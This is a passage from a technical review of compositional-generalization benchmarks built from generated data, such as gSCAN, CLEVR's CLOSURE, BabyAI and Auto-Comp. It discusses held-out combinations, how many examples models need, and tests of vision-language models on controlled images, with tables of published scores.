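The evidence is less clear for the south-west test. The agent reached the correct row or column 78% of the time but never reached the target. Ruis and colleagues saw the same pattern in their baseline, which usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. Both teams found that the models gave the most weight to the correct cell, and concluded that the models could locate the target but not navigate to it. These weights are weaker evidence than the final position, because they don't fully determine what a network does.

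*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) argues that gSCAN mainly tests whether a model can find the target, because the route usually follows directly from the scene. This fits the tests on colour and size, but not the three hard ones, in which the models found the target and still got the actions wrong.

### Adding relations between objects

The remaining errors had little to do with vision, so Qiu and colleagues generated a new task in which the object is harder to find. Its commands describe an object by its relation to another, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The scene also contains distractors, such as a blue square north of a circle of another colour. The task has about 260,000 examples, and the team again held out particular combinations.

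| Test | Kept out of the training data | Baseline | Transformer | Transformer without exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 86.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| Visual | Red squares as target or reference object | 40.1 | 64.4 | 46.7 |
| Relation | Green squares together with blue circles | 86.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Referent | Yellow squares as targets | 5.5 | 49.6 | 10.8 |
| North | Targets directly north of the reference object | 81.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 |
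| South-west | Targets south-west of the reference object | 81.8 | 49.5 | 87.1 |

The exchange between the streams helped with new objects but hurt with new directions, so no version of the model was best on all six tests. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the full transformer overfitted the directions in its training data. Within a year, a better transformer from *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) had nearly closed these gaps, scoring at least 96.5% on all six tests, according to published results collected by Spilsbury and colleagues. It still scored 0% on gSCAN's own south-west test and 22.9% on "pull while spinning".

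### New colours and new questions in CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues included a similar test, CoGenT, in CLEVR. In the training pictures, cubes come in four of the eight colours and cylinders in the other four. The test pictures swap the two sets. A model that has learned to recognise cubes partly by their colour may mistake a red cube for a cylinder. The questions keep the same form, so the test mostly measures how well a model handles a change in the pictures.

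*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps CLEVR's pictures but changes the questions. CLEVR uses phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube" only in certain positions. For example, it never joins such a phrase to another with "or", and never uses one in a question that compares two objects. *CLOSURE* puts these "same as" phrases into seven new positions, all of which CLEVR already fills with spatial phrases such as "left of the ball". This is closer to the Mathilde example than gSCAN's colour and size tests are, because the phrase appears in a new place.

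The team trained several models on CLEVR and tested them without further training. MAC, like FiLM, learns without programs. It looks at the picture repeatedly, guided by different parts of the question. NS-VQA turns the picture into a scene record and the question into a program, then runs the program exactly. FiLM, MAC and NS-VQA had all scored between 97% and 99.8% on CLEVR. The last two columns show models built from one small network per operation. The team gave these models the correct program for each question.

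| Position of the "same as" phrase | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Older modules, correct program | New modules, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spatial phrase | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| In a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
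| Joined by "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| Joined by "or" to a spatial phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| Joined by "and" to a spatial phrase | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |

Comparison questions have yes/no answers, so FiLM's and MAC's scores of about 66% on them are not far above guessing. The team also used the correct programs to find where the models went wrong. NS-VQA runs its programs exactly, so its low scores on "or" and "and" come from translating new sentences into the wrong programs. The older modules, designed by Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, failed even with the right program, so the modules themselves did not work properly in new arrangements. Bahdanau and colleagues traced this to the large blocks of numbers that the modules pass to each other. Their new modules, which pass a short list of numbers instead, came close to their ordinary CLEVR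 scores on most of the tests.

Bahdanau's earlier experiment with a simpler generator gave the opposite result for the older modules. Its questions had the form "Is there an X left of Y?", and the modules, when arranged in a suitable tree, generalized perfectly to new pairs of objects. The CLOSURE study does not explain the discrepancy, so a model's success on one generator's held-out combinations is weak evidence that it will succeed on another's.

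Adding 36 examples of each new kind of question to the training data, 252 in all, recovered much of the lost accuracy. With the correct programs for these examples, NS-VQA rose to 100% on every kind. Without the programs, it reached at least 99.5% on six kinds but only 51.2% on "and", because its search almost never found the right program. MAC improved to 93.0% on "and" but stayed near 80% on comparisons.

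### The three hard gSCAN tests since 2021

Spilsbury and colleagues made the most progress on "pull while spinning" with a general method. For each test command, one model writes similar commands for the same scene, such as one to push the same object while spinning. A second model, trained only on the ordinary training data, carries them out. A third model then receives up to 16 of these solved examples along with the test command.

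During training, the team shuffled which symbol stood for which action, so the third model had to work out each symbol's meaning from the examples. It could therefore learn a pattern such as "four turns, then the action" without tying it to pushing. This method scored 80% on "pull while spinning", compared with 18% without the shuffling and 56% with examples retrieved from the training data instead of written for the scene.

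Relabelling did not help with the other two tests. Even after it, only 6% of the training data has the pattern of turns and steps needed to go south-west, and almost none has the pattern for "cautiously". Another method, recursive decoding, reached 43.6% on the south-west test in 2022. It updates the scene after each action, so once the agent has walked far enough west, the target lies directly south, a direction it was trained on.

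A 2024 version of Spilsbury and colleagues' study also includes LLaMA 3, a pretrained language model, which the team trained further on gSCAN with each scene written as text. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports GPT-3's results on the first 1,000 examples of each test. The table gives scores in percent.

| System | Random | South-west | Cautiously | Pull while spinning |
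|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 100 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| The same design with solved examples | 100 | 3 | 0 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3 with solved examples | 73 | 17 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-3 with hand-written rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA 3 on its own also scored 0% on the random test, so it had not learned the task in this format. Its other zeros are therefore not evidence of how it handles new combinations. GPT-3's perfect scores call for caution because GPT-3 only turned each command into a few facts, such as the verb, the colour and the adverb. A script read the scene, and hand-written rules planned the actions. Those rules already defined what "while spinning" does to any verb, so the combination was not new to the part of the system that had to carry it out.

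No scores on the three hard tests seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. GPT-3 and LLaMA 3 are far behind current models, so their results are a poor guide to current performance.

Recent work with generated data has looked instead at how the training data affects generalization. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) keeps almost all examples of one SCAN construction, "opposite", out of training and adds invented adverbs such as "avaa", which arrange verbs and turns in other orders. It reports that this greater variety helps transformers generalize. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a similar finding, that covering verbs and contexts more evenly in SCAN's training data steadily improves generalization. This may partly explain the failures on gSCAN, which has only three verbs and four adverbs. A model that has seen "while spinning" with just two verbs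 gets little evidence that the phrase can apply to any verb.

More data of the same kind is not always enough. Qi and colleagues trained transformers on 30 million generated puzzles that involve no language. Solving a puzzle means finding a series of moves that turns one grid of numbers into another. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary test puzzles but 55.3% of a set with many moves that partly cancel each other out. The gap remained when solutions were no longer than those in training.

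### Held-out combinations and pretrained models

All these tests depend on knowing what was in a model's training data. Researchers cannot keep red squares out of that data if the model was trained on much of the web. If such a model succeeds on gSCAN's red squares, it may have combined the two words, or its training data may have included the combination many times. To rule out the second explanation, Spilsbury and colleagues trained their main models only on each task's own data.

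Even before large language models, many CLEVR models used image features learned from photographs, so the swapped colours in CoGenT were never entirely new to them. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) still uses CoGenT. A pretrained language model turns a phrase like "the blue square" into a program that scores "blue" and "square" separately and multiplies the scores. This method can handle any new pairing of colour and shape, so the test mainly shows whether the trained networks recognise each property on its own.

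One response is to give a pretrained model solved examples in the prompt, none of which combines "jump" with "twice", and then ask for that combination. But as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, the model has probably had many chances during pretraining to learn how to solve similar problems from examples. Success therefore shows that the finished model can do the task, but not that its training method would produce systematic generalization from limited data.

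Whether this matters depends on the question. To find out if a robot will follow an unusual instruction, it is enough to test the finished model, using the generator to produce instructions that are rare in ordinary text. Comparing learning methods still requires training models from scratch on controlled data. Invented words offer a compromise. The relative-size test would be weak for a pretrained model, which has been trained on many sentences in which "small" depends on context. If an invented word meant "the smaller of the two", the model would have to learn the rule from the examples provided, although it may already have had a lot of practice learning new words that way.

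A pretrained model's failure on a new combination is easier to interpret than its success. If the model reliably carries out "pull the square" and "push the square while spinning" but fails on "pull the square while spinning", its broad pretraining has not enabled it to combine "pull" with "while spinning".

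## Measuring how many examples a model needs

A test score shows what a model can do after training, but not how much data the training took. Two models can both score 99% even if one needed ten times as many examples. Because a generator can keep producing new examples, researchers can directly measure examples to threshold, the number of training examples a model needs to reach a set accuracy on unseen ones.

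Can and Yuret preferred to measure how many examples a model needs because a fixed set can be too small to separate similar models, as SAIL is, or so large that all strong models solve it.

### Counting examples in SAILx

Can and Yuret trained each model on a stream of newly generated examples and checked its accuracy on each batch as it arrived. They kept a moving average of these checks,

*m* = 0.95 × *m* (old) + 0.05 × *a*

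where *a* is the accuracy on the current batch. If the average stands at 88% and the model gets 94% of the next batch right, the average rises to 88.3%. It reacts slowly. A model that jumped from 0% to 100% overnight would need 45 more batches to bring the average above 90%. In exchange, the average is fairly steady, about as precise as a single test on 39 batches if the model's true accuracy is constant. Training stopped when the average reached 90%, and the number of examples used so far was the model's result. Can and Yuret gave up on a model after 250,000 examples.

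They tuned the training settings separately for each model and each type of sentence using golden section search, which finds the best value of a setting by repeatedly cutting off the less promising end of a range.

The grid model, which receives the distance and order of objects, needed fewer examples than the bag-of-features model, or about as many, on almost every type of sentence. They needed about the same number on language-only sentences, where the maze doesn't matter and both models process the words in the same way. The bag-of-features model never reached 90% on two-part sentences, or when the generator could produce any type of sentence. Can and Yuret left the blind model out of the comparison because it fails to reach 90% on most types.

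On the fixed SAILx set, the bag-of-features model scored 84.6% after training on 73,500 examples. On unrestricted sentences, it did not pass 90% even with 250,000, which suggests that it lacks information rather than training examples. But because the test stopped there, it can't distinguish a model that would have passed at 300,000 from one that would never pass.

### BabyAI's language, levels and teacher

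Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) designed the *BabyAI* generator mainly to study how many examples a model needs. They wanted people to be able to teach machines to understand instructions, and saw the amount of data that learning methods require as the main obstacle.

The agent moves through rooms of 6 by 6 cells that contain coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it, as a table of numbers, and cannot see through walls or closed doors. It can turn, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and open doors.

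A small grammar defines the instructions. A description consists of "a" or "the", an optional colour (six choices), an object type (four choices), and an optional location such as "on your left" (four choices). That gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each object type.

| Clause | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| "go to" any object | 280 |
| "pick up" a ball, box or key | 210 |
| "open" a door | 70 |
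| "put" a ball, box or key "next to" any object | 210 × 280 = 58,800 |
| Total | 59,360 |

The word "and" can join two clauses, which makes about 3.5 billion phrases. "Then" or "after you" can join two of these phrases, which makes about 2 × (3.5 billion)², or 2.48 × 10¹⁹, instructions from a vocabulary of only 31 words. Every instruction has an exact meaning, and a program checks whether the agent's actions fulfil it. For "go to a red door", any red door will do. Instructions often leave steps unstated, as people's directions do. An agent told to open a door may first have to find the right key or move a box out of the way.

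Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues listed 13 skills, such as navigating a maze, ignoring irrelevant objects and understanding "pick up", and built 19 levels that require different sets of them. The easiest level is a room with one object. The hardest, BossLevel, requires all 13 skills.

The teacher is a scripted bot that splits an instruction into smaller goals, such as exploring, fetching a key and opening a door, and can interrupt one goal to deal with another. It records the cells it has seen, so its demonstrations never rely on information the agent could not have obtained by exploring.

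### What each level costs

The team trained a network, which had FiLM layers and a memory, to copy the bot's actions (imitation learning). After a million demonstrations per level, it carried out at least 99% of new missions on 11 of the 19 levels. Its lowest success rate was 77%, on BossLevel.

The BabyAI paper estimated the smallest number of demonstrations needed for 99% success on each of six levels. It trained networks on a series of datasets, each about 15% larger than the last, and fitted a smooth curve to the results to find where success reached 99%. It also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, and rewarded them only for completing the mission. The ranges below are 99% intervals, in thousands.

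| Level | Task | Success after 1 million demonstrations (%) | Demonstrations needed | Reinforcement learning attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 100 | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball among other objects | 100 | 49.7–62.0 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Go to the named object in one room | 99.8 | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
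| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 99.4 | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 99.2 | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Go to the named object in a maze of nine rooms | 99.4 | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

The success rates are within a point of each other, but the number of demonstrations varies by a factor of about 35. The two red-ball levels need no language, because the target never changes. GoToLocal uses the same kind of room and only adds the task of working out which object the instruction names, which triples the number of demonstrations. Part of the increase probably comes from learning to recognise the other objects.

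The number of demonstrations a network needs also depends on what produces them and how they are chosen. On GoToLocal, the network needed only 74,000 to 82,000 demonstrations when they came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues attributed this to the agent and the learner having the same network design. The network also needed fewer of the bot's demonstrations when the team chose them interactively. They started with about a thousand, found missions on which the trained network failed, added demonstrations of those, and trained again from scratch. This reduced the number needed to between 93,000 and 107,000 on GoToLocal, and from at least 8,400 to under 1,900 on the easiest red-ball level.

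Training on an easier level first gave mixed results. After training on GoToLocal, the network needed 183,000 to 216,000 demonstrations for GoTo, compared with 341,000 to 409,000 from scratch. After training on a level that teaches only how to get through a maze, it needed more than it did from scratch. Including the demonstrations for GoToLocal itself brings the total for GoTo to roughly 330,000 to 410,000, so the total falls only if the same early training is used for several levels. Using it for GoTo, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal would reduce their combined total by about a quarter.

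Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human could realistically replace the bot.

### How much of gSCAN a model needs

Qiu and colleagues measured learning curves by training their transformer on smaller and smaller portions of gSCAN's roughly 360,000 training examples. On most of the tests it had solved, accuracy began to fall sharply below about 40% of the data, or 144,000 examples. In a version without the exchange between the command and the grid, the drop began at about 70%, or 252,000 examples. With all the data, the two designs had differed by only three points on the random test.

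Qiu and colleagues then generated a smaller version of gSCAN without "cylinder", "blue" and "while zigzagging". It had about 110,000 training examples, and the transformer needed more than 80% of them. They suggest that with fewer words, the model sees fewer combinations from which to learn how to combine words. But 80% of 110,000 is 88,000, well below the 144,000 needed for the larger version. The smaller language required a larger share of its data but probably fewer examples, so the share alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

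Even 88,000 examples is a lot for three verbs, three adverbs, three colours and two shapes.

### What the count depends on

The number of examples a model needs depends on the whole training procedure. On ShapeWorld, for example, the same FiLM network learned spatial relations or failed completely depending on the order of its training data. Tuning each model for each task, as Can and Yuret did, makes the comparison fairer, but the final count leaves out the examples used in trial runs. It also takes a lot of computing. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used between 20 and 50 graphics processors for two weeks, plus at least as much computing for preliminary work.

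Counts from different generators are not comparable. In a stream like SAILx's, a model sees each example once, so any extra practice it needs adds to the count. The BabyAI networks could go over the same demonstrations many times without raising it.

The choice of threshold can change the ranking, since one model may reach 90% quickly and then stall while a slower one continues to 99%. The grid model averaged 91.8% on the fixed SAILx set, so it too might have had no result with a threshold of 95%. On mixed data, a model can also pass a 90% threshold while failing completely on a type of sentence that makes up less than a tenth of the examples. Separate counts for each type, like those for SAILx, avoid this problem.

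The number of examples needed is comparable only between models with the same prior training. A network that starts with random settings has to learn what "red" means from the generator's examples. A pretrained language model was already trained on text that contains the word many times, so counting only the generator's examples would leave out nearly all of its training.

### BabyAI as a test for pretrained agents

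Researchers now often give BabyAI to language models that have had no training on it, in effect measuring the learning curve at zero examples. The model reads a description such as "a red ball 1 step forward" and writes its next action. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested such agents on six games, including BabyAI. They gave each model the rules, the list of actions and its recent history, and counted each mission as completed or failed. Every mission is newly generated, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it, although it may have read about the game. GPT-4o completed 77.6% of 125 missions and Llama 3.1 70B completed 73.2%, according to BALROG's results page, *Baby AI*.

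Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, tested newer models and also trained small ones by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Missions completed (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no further training | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after reinforcement learning | 93.3 |

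GPT-4o did better here than in BALROG, perhaps because the task was easier. *PriorZero* (2026), which follows Xi and colleagues' setup, describes single actions such as "go to red ball 1", whereas BALROG's agents have to turn and move one cell at a time.

The small models clearly made large gains, but the ranking of the top models is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 missions, of which o3 would have completed 85 and the trained 7B model 87. At that size, the 95% interval around a score near 95% is about ±4.5 points. BabyAI can generate unlimited missions, but this comparison has the same weaknesses as a small fixed dataset, with most of the strong models scoring near the maximum.

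*PriorZero* combines a network that learns to predict the effects of actions with suggestions from Qwen2.5-7B. Over 18 BabyAI levels, it earned an average reward of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the network alone. Both systems learned at a similar rate at first and the gap opened later, although a language model's knowledge might be expected to help most in the early stages. The gap was widest on SynthLoc, a level that combines most of the skills, where *PriorZero* reached 0.96 and the network alone learned nothing useful.

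BabyAI was still hard for a strong model in 2026 when the model had to act step by step. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 64 actions per mission on four of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks. The model scored close to the maximum on two other text games, about household chores and science experiments, but not on BabyAI. A program that blocked impossible moves helped little, because the model rarely attempted any. The model did substantially better with a program that kept a map and answered questions about where an unseen object might be.

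The model therefore probably had more trouble searching and keeping track of its position than understanding phrases like "the green key". The evidence is limited because Kumar and colleagues ran this model only once per setup, and their program had access to the generator's rules for placing objects, which the model could not see. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the result may already be out of date.

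All these agents received a text description of the grid. When Paglieri and colleagues added a picture of it, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 77.6% to 62.0% and Llama 3.2 90B's from 55.2% to 28.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at 58.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 25.6% to 43.2%. The standard error of each score is about four points, so the three changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The text already described what the agent could see, so the picture lowered GPT-4o's and Llama's scores without removing any information.

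## Probing pretrained vision-language models with controlled images

When a vision-language model has learned from data that no generator controls, researchers cannot guarantee that it has never seen the held-out combinations. They can still use a generator to make test images that differ in only one way.

Suppose a model counts the pieces on a chessboard correctly in nine pictures out of ten, but in only four out of ten after the program blurs the same pictures. The model and its training are the same in both cases, so the blur must have caused the drop. The comparison doesn't show why blur lowers the model's accuracy, and it applies only to the kind of scene tested, since blur might matter less for larger objects. The model also has to do well on the easiest pictures, because otherwise its errors may come from misinterpreting the question.

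### An object in every cell

CLEVR samples its scenes at random, but in *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) generated every possible scene with one object on a 9 by 9 grid. With four shapes, six colours, three finishes (plain, matte or glossy) and 81 cells, this gives 5,832 pictures. To measure how well a model recognises stars, for example, they average its accuracy over all colours, finishes and cells. Each question ends with a list of possible answers, and their program varies the order.

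They tested five models from 2024 or earlier. Four write answers in words. The fifth, CLIP, only scores how well a picture matches a text, so they scored each possible answer and took the best match as its answer. All scores in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are for scenes with two or three objects.

| Model | Shape | Colour | Finish | Place in the picture | Relative position | Nearest object | Relative size |
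|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 17 | 50 | 11 | 13 | 50 | 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 98 | 88 | 50 | 42 | 24 | 54 | 30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 97 | 76 | 64 | 47 | 38 | 59 | 33 |
| Molmo 7B | 100 | 98 | 59 | 62 | 24 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99 | 99 | 60 | 61 | 46 | 83 | 54 |
| CLIP | 95 | 95 | 49 | 14 | 20 | 51 | 49 |

The models recognised shapes almost perfectly but were poor at relations. Testing every grid cell also revealed weak spots that can't be seen in average accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in 83% of pictures with the object in one top corner and 90% with it in the other, but in nearly 100% with it in the lower part of the grid.

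The scores for relations are worse than they look, because random guessing is too low a baseline. Two objects can occupy the grid in 81 × 80 = 6,480 ways. In 36 × 36 = 1,296 of these, the first object is above and to the left of the second, so a model that always answers "above left" scores 20%. CLIP scored 20% and got no other relation right. LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Molmo did little better, at 24%. In the relative size test, half the pictures show two objects of the same size, so always answering "the same" scores 50%. Qwen2-VL scored only four points higher.

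Rizzoli and colleagues also asked 91 online workers where a yellow star was in each of the 81 pictures. The workers chose the program's answer 73% of the time. They could see the star, but they used the position words differently from the program. The program divides the picture into three equal bands from left to right, while most people used "center" only for the middle column of cells. A model's score of 62% is therefore closer to human performance than it seems.

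### Chess pieces and playing cards

Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, compare their method to an eye test, in which the letters get smaller until the patient can no longer read them. Their program uses Blender, like CLEVR, to render scenes of chess and poker. The experimenter lists the factors that should vary, gives the values for each, and fixes everything else, such as the camera angle and the lighting. If the factors have sets of values *V*₁, *V*₂, ..., *V*ₙ, the program renders every combination,

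*D* = *V*₁ × *V*₂ × ... × *V*ₙ

To test counting under blur, for example, they combined one to four pieces with five levels of blur and made five or ten pictures for each of the 20 combinations, or 100 or 200 in total. The program saves a scene record with each picture. The prompts include "This is not a real chess game" so that the model doesn't rely on knowledge of chess.

The next table shows the percentage of chess pictures that some of the models counted correctly, with 40 pictures for each number of pieces.

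| Model | 1–4 pieces | 5–9 pieces | 10–21 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 75 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87 | 58 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 64 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75 | 61 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75 | 57 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 34 | 17 |

In a separate run with ten pictures for each number of pieces, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when there were only a few pieces. Arnould and colleagues put the limit at five pieces in one part of their paper and at three in another. Ten pictures are too few to settle this, because a model that is right 94% of the time will get ten in a row right more than half the time.

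They examined GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout most closely, changing one or two factors at a time.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| More chess pieces | Wrong by about one piece up to 14, then by more; tended to count too many | Larger errors; tended to count slightly too few |
| More playing cards | Right about half the time up to nine cards, then two or three too few | Also did worse than with chess pieces |
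| Medium to high blur | Accuracy fell from 74% to 55% | Accuracy fell from 59% to 25% |
| Cards overlapping more | Counted too few | Up to five cards too few on average |
| Camera further away | Named the piece correctly in 56% of pictures, compared with 68% at a fixed distance | 45%, compared with 43% |
| Two pieces further apart | Never right about the number of rows between them from four rows up | Never answered more than four rows |

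Varying two factors together shows which one causes the errors. At a given level of blur, GPT-4.1's error relative to the number of pieces stayed about the same or fell as pieces were added, so blur was the main problem. When cards overlapped, its relative error was largest with high overlap and few cards.

The effect of camera distance on GPT-4.1 could be due to chance, since one score comes from 50 pictures and the other from 140. The results of the test with two pieces are also less certain, because it used 50 pictures for all distances together. The table leaves out the paper's scores at low blur because, for most models, they are identical to the paper's scores for ordinary counting with up to 21 pieces.

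The number of objects in a picture is hard to vary on its own. Adding pieces to a board also covers more of it and brings the pieces closer together, and a model could respond to either change rather than to the number. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a newer generator of pictures for counting, therefore records the size of each object, the total area and the spacing, and creates pictures under six controlled conditions.

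Llama 4 Scout's worst failure was in locating a single piece on a 4 by 4 board with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 3. It located 29% of the pieces correctly, compared with 83% for GPT-4.1. Despite a warning in the prompt, it often placed the piece in row or column 7, which exists only on a full-sized chessboard. The failure had little to do with visual perception, because the model was answering as if the board were an ordinary one.

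The wording of the question also matters. Models did better when asked to complete a sentence such as "The number of pieces in the image is:" than to fill in a missing word, and asking them to reason step by step often lowered their scores. How researchers read the answers can matter even more. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), two medical models never marked their answers in the required format, so the team had to find the answers in their free text.

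### Photorealistic pictures from an image model

Chess pieces on a plain board look unlike most pictures in a model's training data. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) describes a five-step program that uses an image model to make test pictures that look like photographs.

1. It picks the content of the picture, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, from lists of 250 objects and 20 colours. In the position test, it picks objects and one of four relations: over, under, to the left of, or to the right of.
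2. It writes a plain caption from a template, ending in "on a white background". A language model, Gemma 3, writes a second caption that puts the same objects in a realistic setting, such as a photography studio.
3. It checks that each colour in the second caption comes directly before the right object, or that each relation comes between the right two. If Gemma fails several times, the program discards both captions.
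4. An image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, draws a picture for each caption.
5. An object detector checks that the right objects are there in the right number, and another check confirms that the plain pictures have a white background. Gemma then answers questions such as "What color is the monitor?", and the program keeps the picture only if every answer is correct.

CLEVR's program builds each picture itself, so it has a record of what the picture contains. Here the program has a record only of what it requested from an image model, which often draws something else. For each test, Sbrolli and colleagues started with 100,000 pairs of captions. The table shows the percentage of pictures that passed all the checks. For plain pictures with two objects in the position test, the percentage has to be worked out from their totals.

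| Test | Plain pictures kept | Realistic pictures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, two objects | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| Colour, three objects | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Position, two objects | about 38 | 30.7 |
| Position, three objects | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Among plain pictures with two coloured objects, 67.6% passed the checks on objects and background, and only 26.4% also passed the check on colours. The image model could draw the right objects but often mixed up their colours, which is the mistake the test looks for in other models. Image models also have trouble with numbers, and *NumBench* (2026) tests how well they count.

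The checks also skew the test towards what the image model draws well. Magenta and olive objects failed more often than objects in common colours, and pictures showing "over" passed more often than those showing "under". Sbrolli and colleagues later tested Gemma, which had an advantage because the program had kept only the pictures on which Gemma answered correctly.

Four graduate-level evaluators checked a sample of 400 pictures, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic checks 94% to 98% of the time. A few percent of the labels are therefore probably wrong. Four other evaluators took the finished test and scored between 93.5% and 97.5%. Most of their mistakes involved unclear depth or similar colours, such as gold and yellow. A difference between two models that both score above 95% would mean little.

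### Counting the false captions

For each picture, a model has to choose the true caption from a list. Sbrolli and colleagues make two kinds of list.

In the swap test, the program creates false captions by exchanging the colours among the objects in every possible way. For "a red cube and a blue sphere", the only false caption is "a blue cube and a red sphere". With three objects, the colours can be arranged in 3! = 6 orders, one of which is correct, so there are five false captions.

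In the confusion test, the program also allows repeats, such as "a red cube and a red sphere" or "a red cube and a blue cube". With two objects, the caption has two places for an object and two for a colour, with two choices for each place. This makes 2⁴ = 16 captions, 15 of which count as false. With three objects, there are 3⁶ = 729 captions, 728 of which count as false.

This count is wrong because one of the 15 supposedly false captions, "a blue sphere and a red cube", means the same as the true caption. With three objects, five of the 728 are reorderings of this kind. Sbrolli and colleagues do not mention removing them, and their 6.3% for random guessing is 1/16, which includes the reordered caption.

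If the test had counted the reordered caption as wrong, even someone who understood the picture perfectly would have had to choose between two true captions, and would have scored about 50%. People scored 97.5% on plain pictures with two coloured objects, so the program must have removed the reordered captions or accepted them as correct. Random guessing would then score 1/15 (6.7%) if they were removed, or 2/16 (12.5%) if they were accepted. Every model scored far higher than either value, so the conclusions don't change.

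### Twenty models that match pictures with captions

Sbrolli and colleagues tested 20 contrastive models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. A contrastive model turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. Many vision-language models that generate answers, including LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, use CLIP to process images.

The table gives percentage scores on plain pictures for people, one of the strongest CLIP models, the largest SigLIP 2 model, and InternVL3, a vision-language model that writes answers. In the three-object confusion tests, people chose from at most 50 captions.

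| Test | Captions to choose from | Random guessing | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | InternVL3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, two objects, swap | 2 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Colour, two objects, confusion | 16 | 6.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 | 74.8 | 97.5 |
| Colour, three objects, swap | 6 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 82.5 | 97.0 |
| Colour, three objects, confusion | 729 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 39.8 | 96.0 |
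| Position, two objects, swap | 2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 97.5 |
| Position, two objects, confusion | 4 | 25.0 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 72.6 | 96.5 |
| Position, three objects, swap | 6 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 51.5 | 95.5 |
| Position, three objects, confusion | 108 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 35.9 | 96.0 |

On plain pictures with three coloured objects, all 20 contrastive models scored between 14% and 19% on the swap test, about what guessing would give. They scored far above chance on the confusion test, so they could tell which objects and colours were in the picture but not which colour belonged to which object.

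The models had no such trouble with single objects. The best ones picked the right colour for one object out of 20 about 90% of the time. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025), in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, found much the same using pictures they made with an image model. The pictures showed each of 67 kinds of object in nine colours, three sizes and two textures, so that a model could not rely on apples usually being red. CLIP and SigLIP chose the right colour word almost every time. They did much worse at size. CLIP's accuracy ranged from 30% to 47%, compared with 25% for guessing, depending on the word used for "large" or "small".

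Models scored lower on the confusion test than on the swap test in every row, which Sbrolli and colleagues take as a sign of a deeper weakness, a tendency to choose captions with repeated words. A longer list gives any imperfect model more ways to go wrong, but people's scores barely changed, which supports this interpretation. The position test with two objects is an exception. Its confusion list adds only captions such as "a chair over a chair", and SigLIP 2 scored 57.2% with it, compared with 57.4% on the swap test, so nearly all its mistakes came from reversing the relation.

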